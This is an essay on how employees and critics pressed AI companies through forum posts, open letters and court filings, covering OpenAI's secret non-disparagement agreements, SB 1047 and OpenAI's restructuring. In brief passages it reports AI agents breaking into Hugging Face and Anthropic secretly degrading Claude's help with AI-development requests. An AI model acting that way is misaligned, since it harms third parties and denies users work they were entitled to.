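LessWrong users had already tried a more systematic method on OpenAI. On 30 May 2024, a user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which took its idea from "warrant canaries". A US telecommunications company that receives a secret government order for customer data may be forbidden to say so. Some companies therefore published a statement that they had never received such an order. If they later deleted it, readers could infer that they had received one. The post applied this idea to OpenAI's former staff. The more of them said they were free to speak, the easier it would be to interpret the silence of the rest.

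The results were almost useless for estimating how many people OpenAI had released. Only five people had reported a release, but the count would have been the same if OpenAI had released all 500 or so and one in a hundred had announced it. The method works better on a person who has a strong reason to answer. Suppose half of all released people in prominent jobs would say so when a post named them. Someone still under the ban would stay silent, so silence would double the odds that the person was still bound. If only one in a hundred released people would speak up, silence would raise those odds by about 1 per cent.

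The post named people in prominent jobs because aysja worried that officials and safety testers might be judging OpenAI while bound by a secret agreement not to criticise it. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service replied that they had never signed one. Painter's colleague Beth Barnes said that OpenAI had recently released her from hers. The post was edited to remove all four from its list of concerns.

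Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under one of the agreements, disputed how much the concern mattered, arguing that people in such jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to look partisan. He also thought that a clause the post described as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business barred only interference with its business relationships. A 1 June update to the post included his objection and acknowledged that he might be right. On the first point, other commenters argued more convincingly that although a tester may have good reasons to be discreet, the public can't weigh a legal obligation that nobody has disclosed.

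### A much broader charge

On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin published a long LessWrong post, "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", with one section on the secret agreements. Samin also alleged that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors the impression that it would not release models more capable than its competitors', and that it then released one, Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024. He accused the company of lobbying to weaken or block safety laws that it seemed to favour in public. He wrote that it had removed commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy without saying so, including a promise to plan for a pause in training. He doubted that its board, or the trust that appoints some of the directors, could resist commercial pressure. He drew on public documents and on sources he did not name.

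He asked Anthropic's leaders to answer a list of questions publicly, and asked its staff to press for stronger governance or consider stopping their work on making AI more capable. No official reply from the company is on record, and no change in its governance is known to have followed. A member of Anthropic's alignment team replied in the comments, speaking for himself. He rejected the claim that Anthropic had tried to kill a California safety bill, and the claim that it had behaved better than its rivals only because of pressure from its own staff. He called the claim that it had lobbied to weaken the bill "complicated". He wrote that he had non-public information that pointed the other way, which readers could not check.

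Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that most of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, complained that "untrustworthy" gave no standard for comparing Anthropic with other companies. He wanted fewer, better-supported claims. Samin replied that a plain verdict on a whole organisation can be accurate, and asked for specific errors. Readers found that a supposed quotation from an employee was really someone else's recollection, and Samin deleted it and apologised. But much of the discussion was about Samin's earlier posts, his motives and even his nationality, and a manager at Anthropic could have read all of it without finding a question the company urgently needed to answer.

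Habryka may have succeeded partly because his claim was narrow, but he also asked for much less than Samin did. A company gives up almost nothing by letting people mention an old contract, but it could give up a great deal by granting outsiders real power over its decisions. Samin wrote mainly for people deciding whether to work at Anthropic, and if some of them turned down a job after reading him, nobody outside would know.

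One episode in Samin's post lets us compare a narrow claim with a broad one at the same company. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the next level of safety tests before its models reached the current one. Someone unconnected with the company pointed this out in a LessWrong comment. Anthropic acknowledged the change in the list of revisions for the next version of the policy, although Samin says it attributed the change to the wrong version. The comment may have prompted the acknowledgement, or staff may have noticed the omission themselves.

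### A complaint from 2026

The closest documented case from 2026 began on a personal blog. Anthropic had published a 319-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 10 June, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reported a detail that the blogger Jonathon Ready had found in it. Anthropic had deliberately made Claude less effective at requests aimed at developing advanced language models, and the complaint was that users would not know when this happened. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Sabotage AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic had backed down by the early hours of 11 June. It apologised and said users should be able to see what safeguards were in place.

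Ready didn't need an inside source, because Anthropic had published the evidence itself. Anthropic also retreated quickly partly because of who was affected. Researchers who pay for Claude had reason to complain to the company directly, and their complaints could have produced the same retreat without any blog. As with the secret agreements, Anthropic apologised for hiding something, and a company can disclose a restriction without lifting it.

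### The limits, and the case for starting there

Most people who might care about an AI company's conduct never read LessWrong, and many who tried, including legislators' assistants, would struggle with the vocabulary. For example, when a reader asked Habryka whether his source had been under contract, he declined to answer for reasons of "glommarization", meaning a policy of never confirming or denying.

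Parts of the record can also change or disappear. Habryka, Nanda, aysja and Samin all edited their writing, mostly to make it more accurate, but later readers may not see the version that a company answered. Part of Samin's case concerned a public remark by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, about the company's policy on releasing models. The remark had been taken down, and the LessWrong user who described it was relying on having seen it earlier. Some people keep separate records for this reason. AI Lab Watch's *new page integrity* announced a page that collects incidents in which AI companies broke promises or misled people. Its author had given up on adding overall verdicts because he had little confidence in his own, and he warned readers not to judge a company by the length of its entry.

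Social ties are harder to correct for. Nanda had encouraged friends to join Anthropic, and he said he would consider going back. His mild verdict may be sincere, and his confirmation of an embarrassing fact about the company is more believable because he likes it. But people who hope to work with a company again have a reason to soften their criticism, and readers seldom know who they are. The man who made the accusation also ran the forum where the company had to answer it.

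A forum is still a sensible place for a critic with one specific claim to start, if the people who could confirm it read the site. Posting takes little effort, and readers will find mistakes before the critic repeats them to a reporter or under oath. The engineer who remembers a skipped safety test could publicly ask her former employer whether it ran that test before release. The company or her colleagues from the meeting might answer. Since a post can close off other venues, she should talk to a lawyer, and possibly a reporter, before she writes it.

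## Signed open letters, from the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

A critic who posts alone takes all the risk, and readers may dismiss her as one person with a grudge. Signing an open letter with colleagues reduces both problems, but she has to accept wording that everyone else will sign, which is often weaker than she would have chosen.

This bargain took different forms in five prominent letters about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, asked for a pause in training the largest AI models. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence about the risk of human extinction. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. That September, about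 120 employees backed a California bill called SB 1047. In July 2026 more than a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was about being able to slow AI development if needed.

| Letter | Signatures | What the signatories asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (pause) | 31,810 by August 2026 | AI companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company announced a pause |
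| May 2023 (extinction) | Over 300 on the first day | The world should treat extinction from AI as a priority | The heads of three leading AI companies signed it themselves |
| June 2024 (right to warn) | 13, six of them anonymous | AI companies should make four promises to employees who raise concerns | Companies met parts of two; California lawmakers took up one of the arguments |
| September 2024 (SB 1047) | About 120 | California should adopt the bill | The governor vetoed it, then signed a milder one a year later |
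| July 2026 (pacing) | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; no federal programme to build the tools is known by early October 2026 |

The number of signatures is a poor way to rank these letters. Anyone could add a name to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). CAIS published only the names of people it considered prominent enough, and the 2026 letter was for employees of the companies that build the most advanced models.

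### The pause letter and the six months after it

FLI's letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for the pause to start immediately, include all the key companies, and be public and verifiable. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and added, "That point is now." The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

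The six months had run out by late September 2023. Google had said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. In July, Anthropic had released Claude 2 and Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI. Only OpenAI looked as if it might have complied. Altman had said in April, without offering anything outsiders could verify, that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But he had also criticised the letter, and OpenAI, having just finished GPT-4, may have needed months to prepare its next model anyway.

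Governments did not impose a moratorium either. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), FLI's own assessment a year later, credits the letter with a global debate about whether to halt such experiments. The letter made headlines around the world, but ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, and politicians would have been discussing AI in 2023 anyway. On the five-grade scale, the letter got a reply.

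CAIS asked for much less than the pause letter in its statement of 30 May 2023, which said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at launch, including Altman. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed as well. None of the three had signed the pause letter.

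The sentence didn't require anyone to do anything, so no company could fail to comply with it. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge, according to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately worried about extinction could now see that hundreds of prominent people had said so, and that her colleagues had seen it too. The statement achieved this as soon as it appeared, and afterwards the heads of the leading companies could hardly call the worry a fringe one.

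### Thirteen signatures and four principles

The letter of 4 June 2024 appeared twelve days after OpenAI promised not to enforce its ban on criticism by former staff. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and four of the six who signed anonymously still worked there. Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda were among those who signed under their own names. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

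The signatories argued that AI companies know things about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to share them. Employees could tell the public, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers break no law. The signatories therefore asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

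1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
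4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle would let employees go to the public until their company had the adequate anonymous process described in the second. After that, they would have to try the process first, so a company that feared leaks could make them less likely by setting one up. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a defence of the principles by Saunders, one of the signatories, separated trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The engineer's memory of a skipped safety test belongs in the second category, because no competitor could build a model from it.

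| Principle | Who adopted it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on criticism | OpenAI for most former staff; Anthropic for safety concerns | OpenAI kept its mutual agreements in force, and Anthropic's position on other criticism was unclear |
| 2. Anonymous reporting | Anthropic had an internal line by July 2024; a 2025 California law requires large developers to have one | A route to an independent organisation |
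| 3. Open criticism | No company is known to have adopted it in full | Clear permission to speak to the public |
| 4. Protection for going public | No company is known to have adopted it | California's law protects reports to the authorities, not to the press |

The letter deserves little credit for the first row, because OpenAI had already given way and Anthropic says it had begun to. When Nanda signed the letter, his agreement with Anthropic still barred him from revealing that the agreement existed, so he couldn't say that the practice he was asking companies to abandon had affected him.

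The letter's influence is easier to trace in the California legislature, which was then considering SB 1047, a bill to make developers test their most expensive AI models for catastrophic risks. Two weeks after the letter came out, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), began by quoting the letter's opening paragraphs. At that stage, the bill protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was not complying with it. State senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, promised the committee that he would expand these protections.

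The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explained that a later version of the bill let employees report any model capable of causing critical harm. This addressed the signatories' complaint that the law protected only reports of illegal conduct. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Her reason matches Vox's reporting at least as well as it matches the letter, and OpenAI had also just disbanded a safety team. The idea that dangerous conduct may be legal matches the letter more closely.

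That idea survived the veto of SB 1047. After vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, who observed in their report that conduct can pose a clear risk and breach a company's own policies without breaking any law. Encode AI, a campaign group, supported the next bill, SB 53. Its *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) pointed out that the bill followed this advice by protecting employees who report evidence of catastrophic risks. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so one of the letter's arguments ended up in an enacted law, the highest grade on the scale. However, the experts drew on rules for reporting risks in cybersecurity and might have reached the same conclusion without the letter.

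### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to assess whether such a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable precautions. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly later approved the bill. Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto it.

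Axios reported the employees' statement on 9 September in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks. They included Hinton, Jan Leike and xAI's head of legal. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cited a count of 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those who used their names were contradicting their employers while the governor was considering the bill, which makes their support more credible than a stranger's signature on the pause letter.

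Opponents of SB 1047 also signed letters. More than 130 start-up founders signed one circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and eight business and policy groups asked for a veto in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi also objected to the bill. Anthropic had obtained amendments so that a developer would face punishment only if its model harmed the public, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company still declined to explicitly support or oppose the final text.

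Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He worried about curtailing innovation and wanted any rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

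The employees' statement didn't answer these objections. The employees had told Newsom that the risks were serious and that companies could test for them, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. They could have argued from experience that the cost of training was a reasonable guide to which models needed testing. Newsom might have vetoed the bill anyway. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used in training, so this objection can't have been the whole reason for the veto. SB 53 was easier for companies to accept because it mostly requires them to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

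### "Pacing the Frontier"

The fifth letter came out on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wanted the US government to help build tools to control the pace, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list from that day shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total was above 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and stood at 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Many signatories were in charge of the work they wanted to be able to slow, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief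 scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter. According to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for tools to pace and, if necessary, slow AI development. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

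A security breach, rather than the letter, may have persuaded OpenAI. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He might have said much the same without the letter, but it gave OpenAI a ready-made text to endorse while the breach was in the news.

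The US government's response is harder to assess than the companies'. The signatories wanted a means of controlling how fast AI advances across companies and countries, so domestic safety rules or general talks with other countries about AI would not meet their request. Some state politicians shared their alarm. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers behind three state laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a "warning shot". But states can't run an international effort, and the lawmakers began with the hacking incidents, which would have alarmed them without any letter.

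### Many signatures or a specific demand

Thirteen employees signed the four principles, about 120 supported a particular bill, and more than a thousand signed a request for tools for possible future use. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi thought the last group had chosen its words about as well as it could. He would have preferred more explicit language about extinction, but judged that the drafters had got as much into the text as this many people would sign, partly by asking for preparations rather than action and partly by avoiding the word "pause".

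Weaker wording makes each signature less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 500 want AI development to slow down now and 500 only want the option to slow it down.

| | Signatories who want a slowdown now | Signatories who only want the option | Total | Share who want a slowdown now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for the option | 150 | 100 | 250 | 60% |
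| Letter asking for a slowdown now | 75 | 10 | 85 | 88% |

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" differed widely in their published comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. An official would therefore be wrong to assume that all 1,324 signatories favour slowing down.

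A thousand signatures also count for less than a thousand independent judgements, because colleagues read the same internal reports and notice who else has signed. For anonymous signatures, readers must also trust the organisers to have checked them. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous, even though the chief executive of one of the companies was on the list. Some may have signed before they knew that, and others may have been more afraid of how a future employer would react than their current one.

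Employees don't always have to weaken a demand to get signatures. In November 2023 about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The demand was very specific, but nearly all the staff already agreed with it, and many stood to lose money if the company collapsed. In 2026 almost a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported. Employees may find it easier to agree that their employer should refuse something than to agree on rules for a whole industry.

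The recipient matters as much as the wording. The employees who backed SB 1047 were writing to one official, who had to make a decision by a fixed date. "Not For Private Gain", a 2025 letter about OpenAI's restructuring, was addressed to attorneys general who had legal power over the company. "The US government" is a much vaguer recipient, since each department can assume that another will handle it.

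### When the company agrees

A company's endorsement of an open letter can mean that its critics have won, or that they asked for nothing it minded giving. The 2026 letter required nothing of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is probably true, but it also gives any company that carries on a convenient excuse. In its statement of support, which thezvi reproduced, OpenAI said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not explain how anyone would recognise that point. Its chief executive had also signed the extinction statement, which committed him to nothing, but the company opposed a California bill that would have bound it by law.

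Still, there is a reasonable case for welcoming the endorsement. Critics can quote it if OpenAI later lobbies against the tools it said it hoped to help develop. A politician who wants to act also needn't worry that the whole industry will oppose her, as much of it did over SB 1047. And companies don't endorse every popular letter. Willison noted that Anthropic didn't sign another prominent letter in July 2026, which defended AI models that anyone can download.

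How much the endorsement helps also depends on why the companies are racing. Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example with two companies, each scores 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone scores 0. If racing alone scores 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning that its rival would also like to slow down makes no difference. But if racing alone scores only 2, because the managers fear an accident, the game is what game theorists call an assurance game. Each company would then prefer to slow down, provided it is confident that the other will.

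In an assurance game, a public list of senior names is valuable because it gives each company more confidence in the others. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave a similar reason for signing. He thought the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In a true prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs would help, such as inspections with penalties for cheating. The companies could show which game they think they are in by starting to design the mechanisms Schulman suggested, which they can do without the government.

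### Objections, and the organisers' replies

Some people took the pause letter for an attack on AI research in general. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted to pause only the training of models larger than GPT-4, and that other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. Several researchers who study the harms of existing AI complained that the letter distracted from those harms. The letter did mention propaganda and the automation of jobs, alongside the loss of control of civilisation, but the pause it proposed would have done nothing about systems already in use.

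A third complaint was that a pause would help whoever ignored it. FLI tried to address this by insisting that all key actors take part, but it had no way to make them. The 2026 signatories did better because they treated the lack of an enforcement mechanism as the problem to solve.

Organisers also have to decide whose signatures to accept. Early versions of FLI's list included people who had never signed. CAIS avoided this by making signatories confirm their email addresses and by checking names before publishing them. Supporters who had persuaded well-known people to sign then complained that those names were missing from the list, and worried that public attention would fade before they appeared. The organisers replied that they were working as fast as they could, and that the statement would carry more authority if every name met a certain standard. Checking names first was probably the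 right choice, because the statement's whole purpose was to show who agreed with it.

### Whether letters change opinion or policy

No known published study has measured whether any of these five letters changed public opinion or a policy. Researchers could test the effect on opinion fairly easily by showing a letter to a random half of survey respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's. The effect on policy is harder to test because a legislature makes each decision only once and under many influences. Research on advocacy in general mostly finds no effect on policy, so it gives little reason for optimism about these letters.

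The California committee's analysis is the best direct evidence that letters reach lawmakers. Besides the June 2024 letter, the staff quoted the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full. But the state Senate had passed SB 1047 before the June 2024 letter appeared, and staff who favour a bill will look for quotations that support it. Some of the people behind the letters were also lobbying. The bill's official sponsors included the political arm of CAIS and Encode Justice, which later became Encode AI and helped organise the 2026 letter. When a statement and a lobbying campaign come from the same organisation, outsiders can't easily tell which persuaded a legislator.

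An older FLI document had more success with California's legislature. In 2017 FLI coordinated the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for developing AI, including a call to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis endorsed them, and they now have 5,720 signatures. The legislature formally endorsed them in 2018 but didn't require anything of any company. In the pause letter five years later, FLI complained that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race".

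## A court brief and a letter to attorneys general: OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

In April 2025, two groups of critics argued to officials with legal power over OpenAI that the company would betray its charitable purpose if it freed its business from its nonprofit's control. Twelve former employees asked a federal judge to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and a group that included five of them wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The judge refused the brief. Eighteen days after the date of the letter, OpenAI abandoned the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but Delaware had by then been reviewing the plan for almost seven months.

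### What OpenAI planned to change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI capped investors' profits and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit.

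In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, or PBC, a company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders. The PBC would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported a further motive. After the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors told him they never again wanted the board to be able to put their money at risk.

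Suppose OpenAI has a profitable new model and its safety staff want another three months to test it. The directors of a charity must put its purpose first, so if the mission requires the delay, they have to accept the lost profit. If they don't, the attorney general can sue them on behalf of the people the charity is meant to benefit. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh the delay against the loss to shareholders, and they owe no legal duty to the public. Only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue them for neglecting the mission. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) writes in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that legal scholars could not find any case in which someone had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

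### The briefs that the judge accepted

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He also asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the restructuring until the trial.

Encode, a campaign group that had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, supported this request in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), filed on 27 December. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode cited a 2020 case in which Gonzalez Rogers had let outsiders file briefs. She accepted Encode's brief too, so critics can sometimes file one without the company's consent.

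Encode had found a legal question that an outsider could help with. When a preliminary injunction would affect people beyond the parties, the court has to consider the public interest, and neither Musk nor OpenAI was a natural spokesman for the public. Encode argued its case in three steps:

- The safety of advanced AI matters to everyone, as Altman had accepted when he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.
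- The restructuring would weaken safety by replacing directors who must put the mission first with directors who need only balance it against profit.
- Control over AGI is itself an asset of the charity, and no price could make up for losing it.

The second step relied on two existing safeguards. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. Encode asked how a company that must seek a return for investors could legally keep that promise. It also quoted a text message from October 2022 in which Altman wrote that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

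The other accepted brief came from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who disclosed in it that her office was investigating the restructuring (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025). A judge deciding whether to freeze a transaction would want to know that a regulator was already examining it. Musk's lawyers replied that the investigation was welcome but late and could not protect his interests (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025).

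Encode got its argument before Gonzalez Rogers, but in March 2025 she denied the injunction it had supported. She did offer to hold an early trial.

### The brief that she refused

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the former employees' request on 11 April. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Jacob Hilton and Richard Ngo, who had both argued about AI companies on LessWrong.

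The former employees wrote that the nonprofit structure was central to OpenAI's mission and a key reason they and many others had joined, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. They argued that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control, as Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reported.

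One of the twelve, Todor Markov, attached his own three-page declaration. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other things too, including his commitment to the Charter, which he had come to see as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff.

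Markov had moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason to discount what he said. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, and a declaration filed in federal court is normally made under penalty of perjury. These risks make it likely that he believed what he wrote. They are weaker evidence for his inference about the Charter, because a chief executive who lied about an embarrassing contract might still have meant what he said about the mission.

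Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote to an order in early May. She wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. She did not say that any of the assertions were false.

The stage of the case explains most of the difference between the three filings. By April the judge had ruled on the injunction, and OpenAI was asking her to dismiss Musk's claims before trial. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the lawsuit are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so twelve more people vouching for those facts could not help her decide.

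| Who filed | What the judge was deciding | What the filer offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, December 2024 | Whether to freeze the restructuring, and whether that would serve the public | An argument about the public interest, built on public documents | Accepted |
| Delaware's attorney general, December 2024 | The same | News that a regulator was reviewing the plan | Accepted |
| Twelve former employees, April 2025 | Whether Musk's claims could go ahead if his facts were true | Their own accounts of working at OpenAI | Refused |

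The former employees still got most of the publicity they could have hoped for. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) and reports in other outlets covered the filing within a day, weeks before the judge ruled on it. The brief stayed on the court's public docket as an attachment to the request, and anyone investigating OpenAI could now find twelve named people with relevant knowledge. OpenAI answered Goldman's questions by restating its position that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere," but didn't address what Markov had said about Altman.

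The drawback was that they appeared in headlines as being on Musk's side. An outsider in a lawsuit usually has to support one party's request, and here that party was a billionaire with a competing AI company. OpenAI used the association the following month.

### Research on amicus briefs

The best-known studies of whether amicus briefs influence judges concern the US Supreme Court. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, by Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill (2000), examined about 6,000 cases over fifty years. A party with one or two supporting briefs won somewhat more often than expected when its opponent had none. A larger lead in the number of briefs brought no further gain. This suggests that briefs help by giving the justices information, since repeating an argument adds little new information. The US government's lawyers did especially well when they filed in support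 of a party.

Janet Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, looked at which groups filed briefs in cases between 1946 and 2001. They measured a group's power by its position in the network of organisations that sign briefs together. When both sides had similar numbers of briefs, the side with the more powerful groups had an advantage. When one side had many more briefs, the groups' power made little difference.

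Neither study is strong evidence of cause and effect, because experienced groups may choose to join cases they expect to win. The results are also hard to apply to a trial court, because the Supreme Court mostly decides questions of law after other courts have settled the facts. It also rarely rejects briefs, whereas Gonzalez Rogers rejected one. The research does fit what happened to the three briefs in one respect, since the two she accepted contained something useful for her decision.

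### A letter to two regulators

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) is dated 17 April. Its organisers gave it to OpenAI's board on 22 April and published it the next day. More than thirty people signed, including ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several professors of corporate law. Five of the former employees had also signed the brief. Other signatories included Lessig, two of Encode's staff, and Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had filed Encode's brief.

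Writing to the attorneys general was the best decision they made. OpenAI needed the approval of both offices, as Goldman (2025) explained in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, oversees charities that hold assets in the state, and Jennings oversees those registered in Delaware. Neither had to wait for a motion or confine the inquiry to one legal question. The engineer who remembers a skipped safety test could have written to Jennings during the review, and Jennings's staff could have asked OpenAI for the results. Gonzalez Rogers would have refused to consider the same fact.

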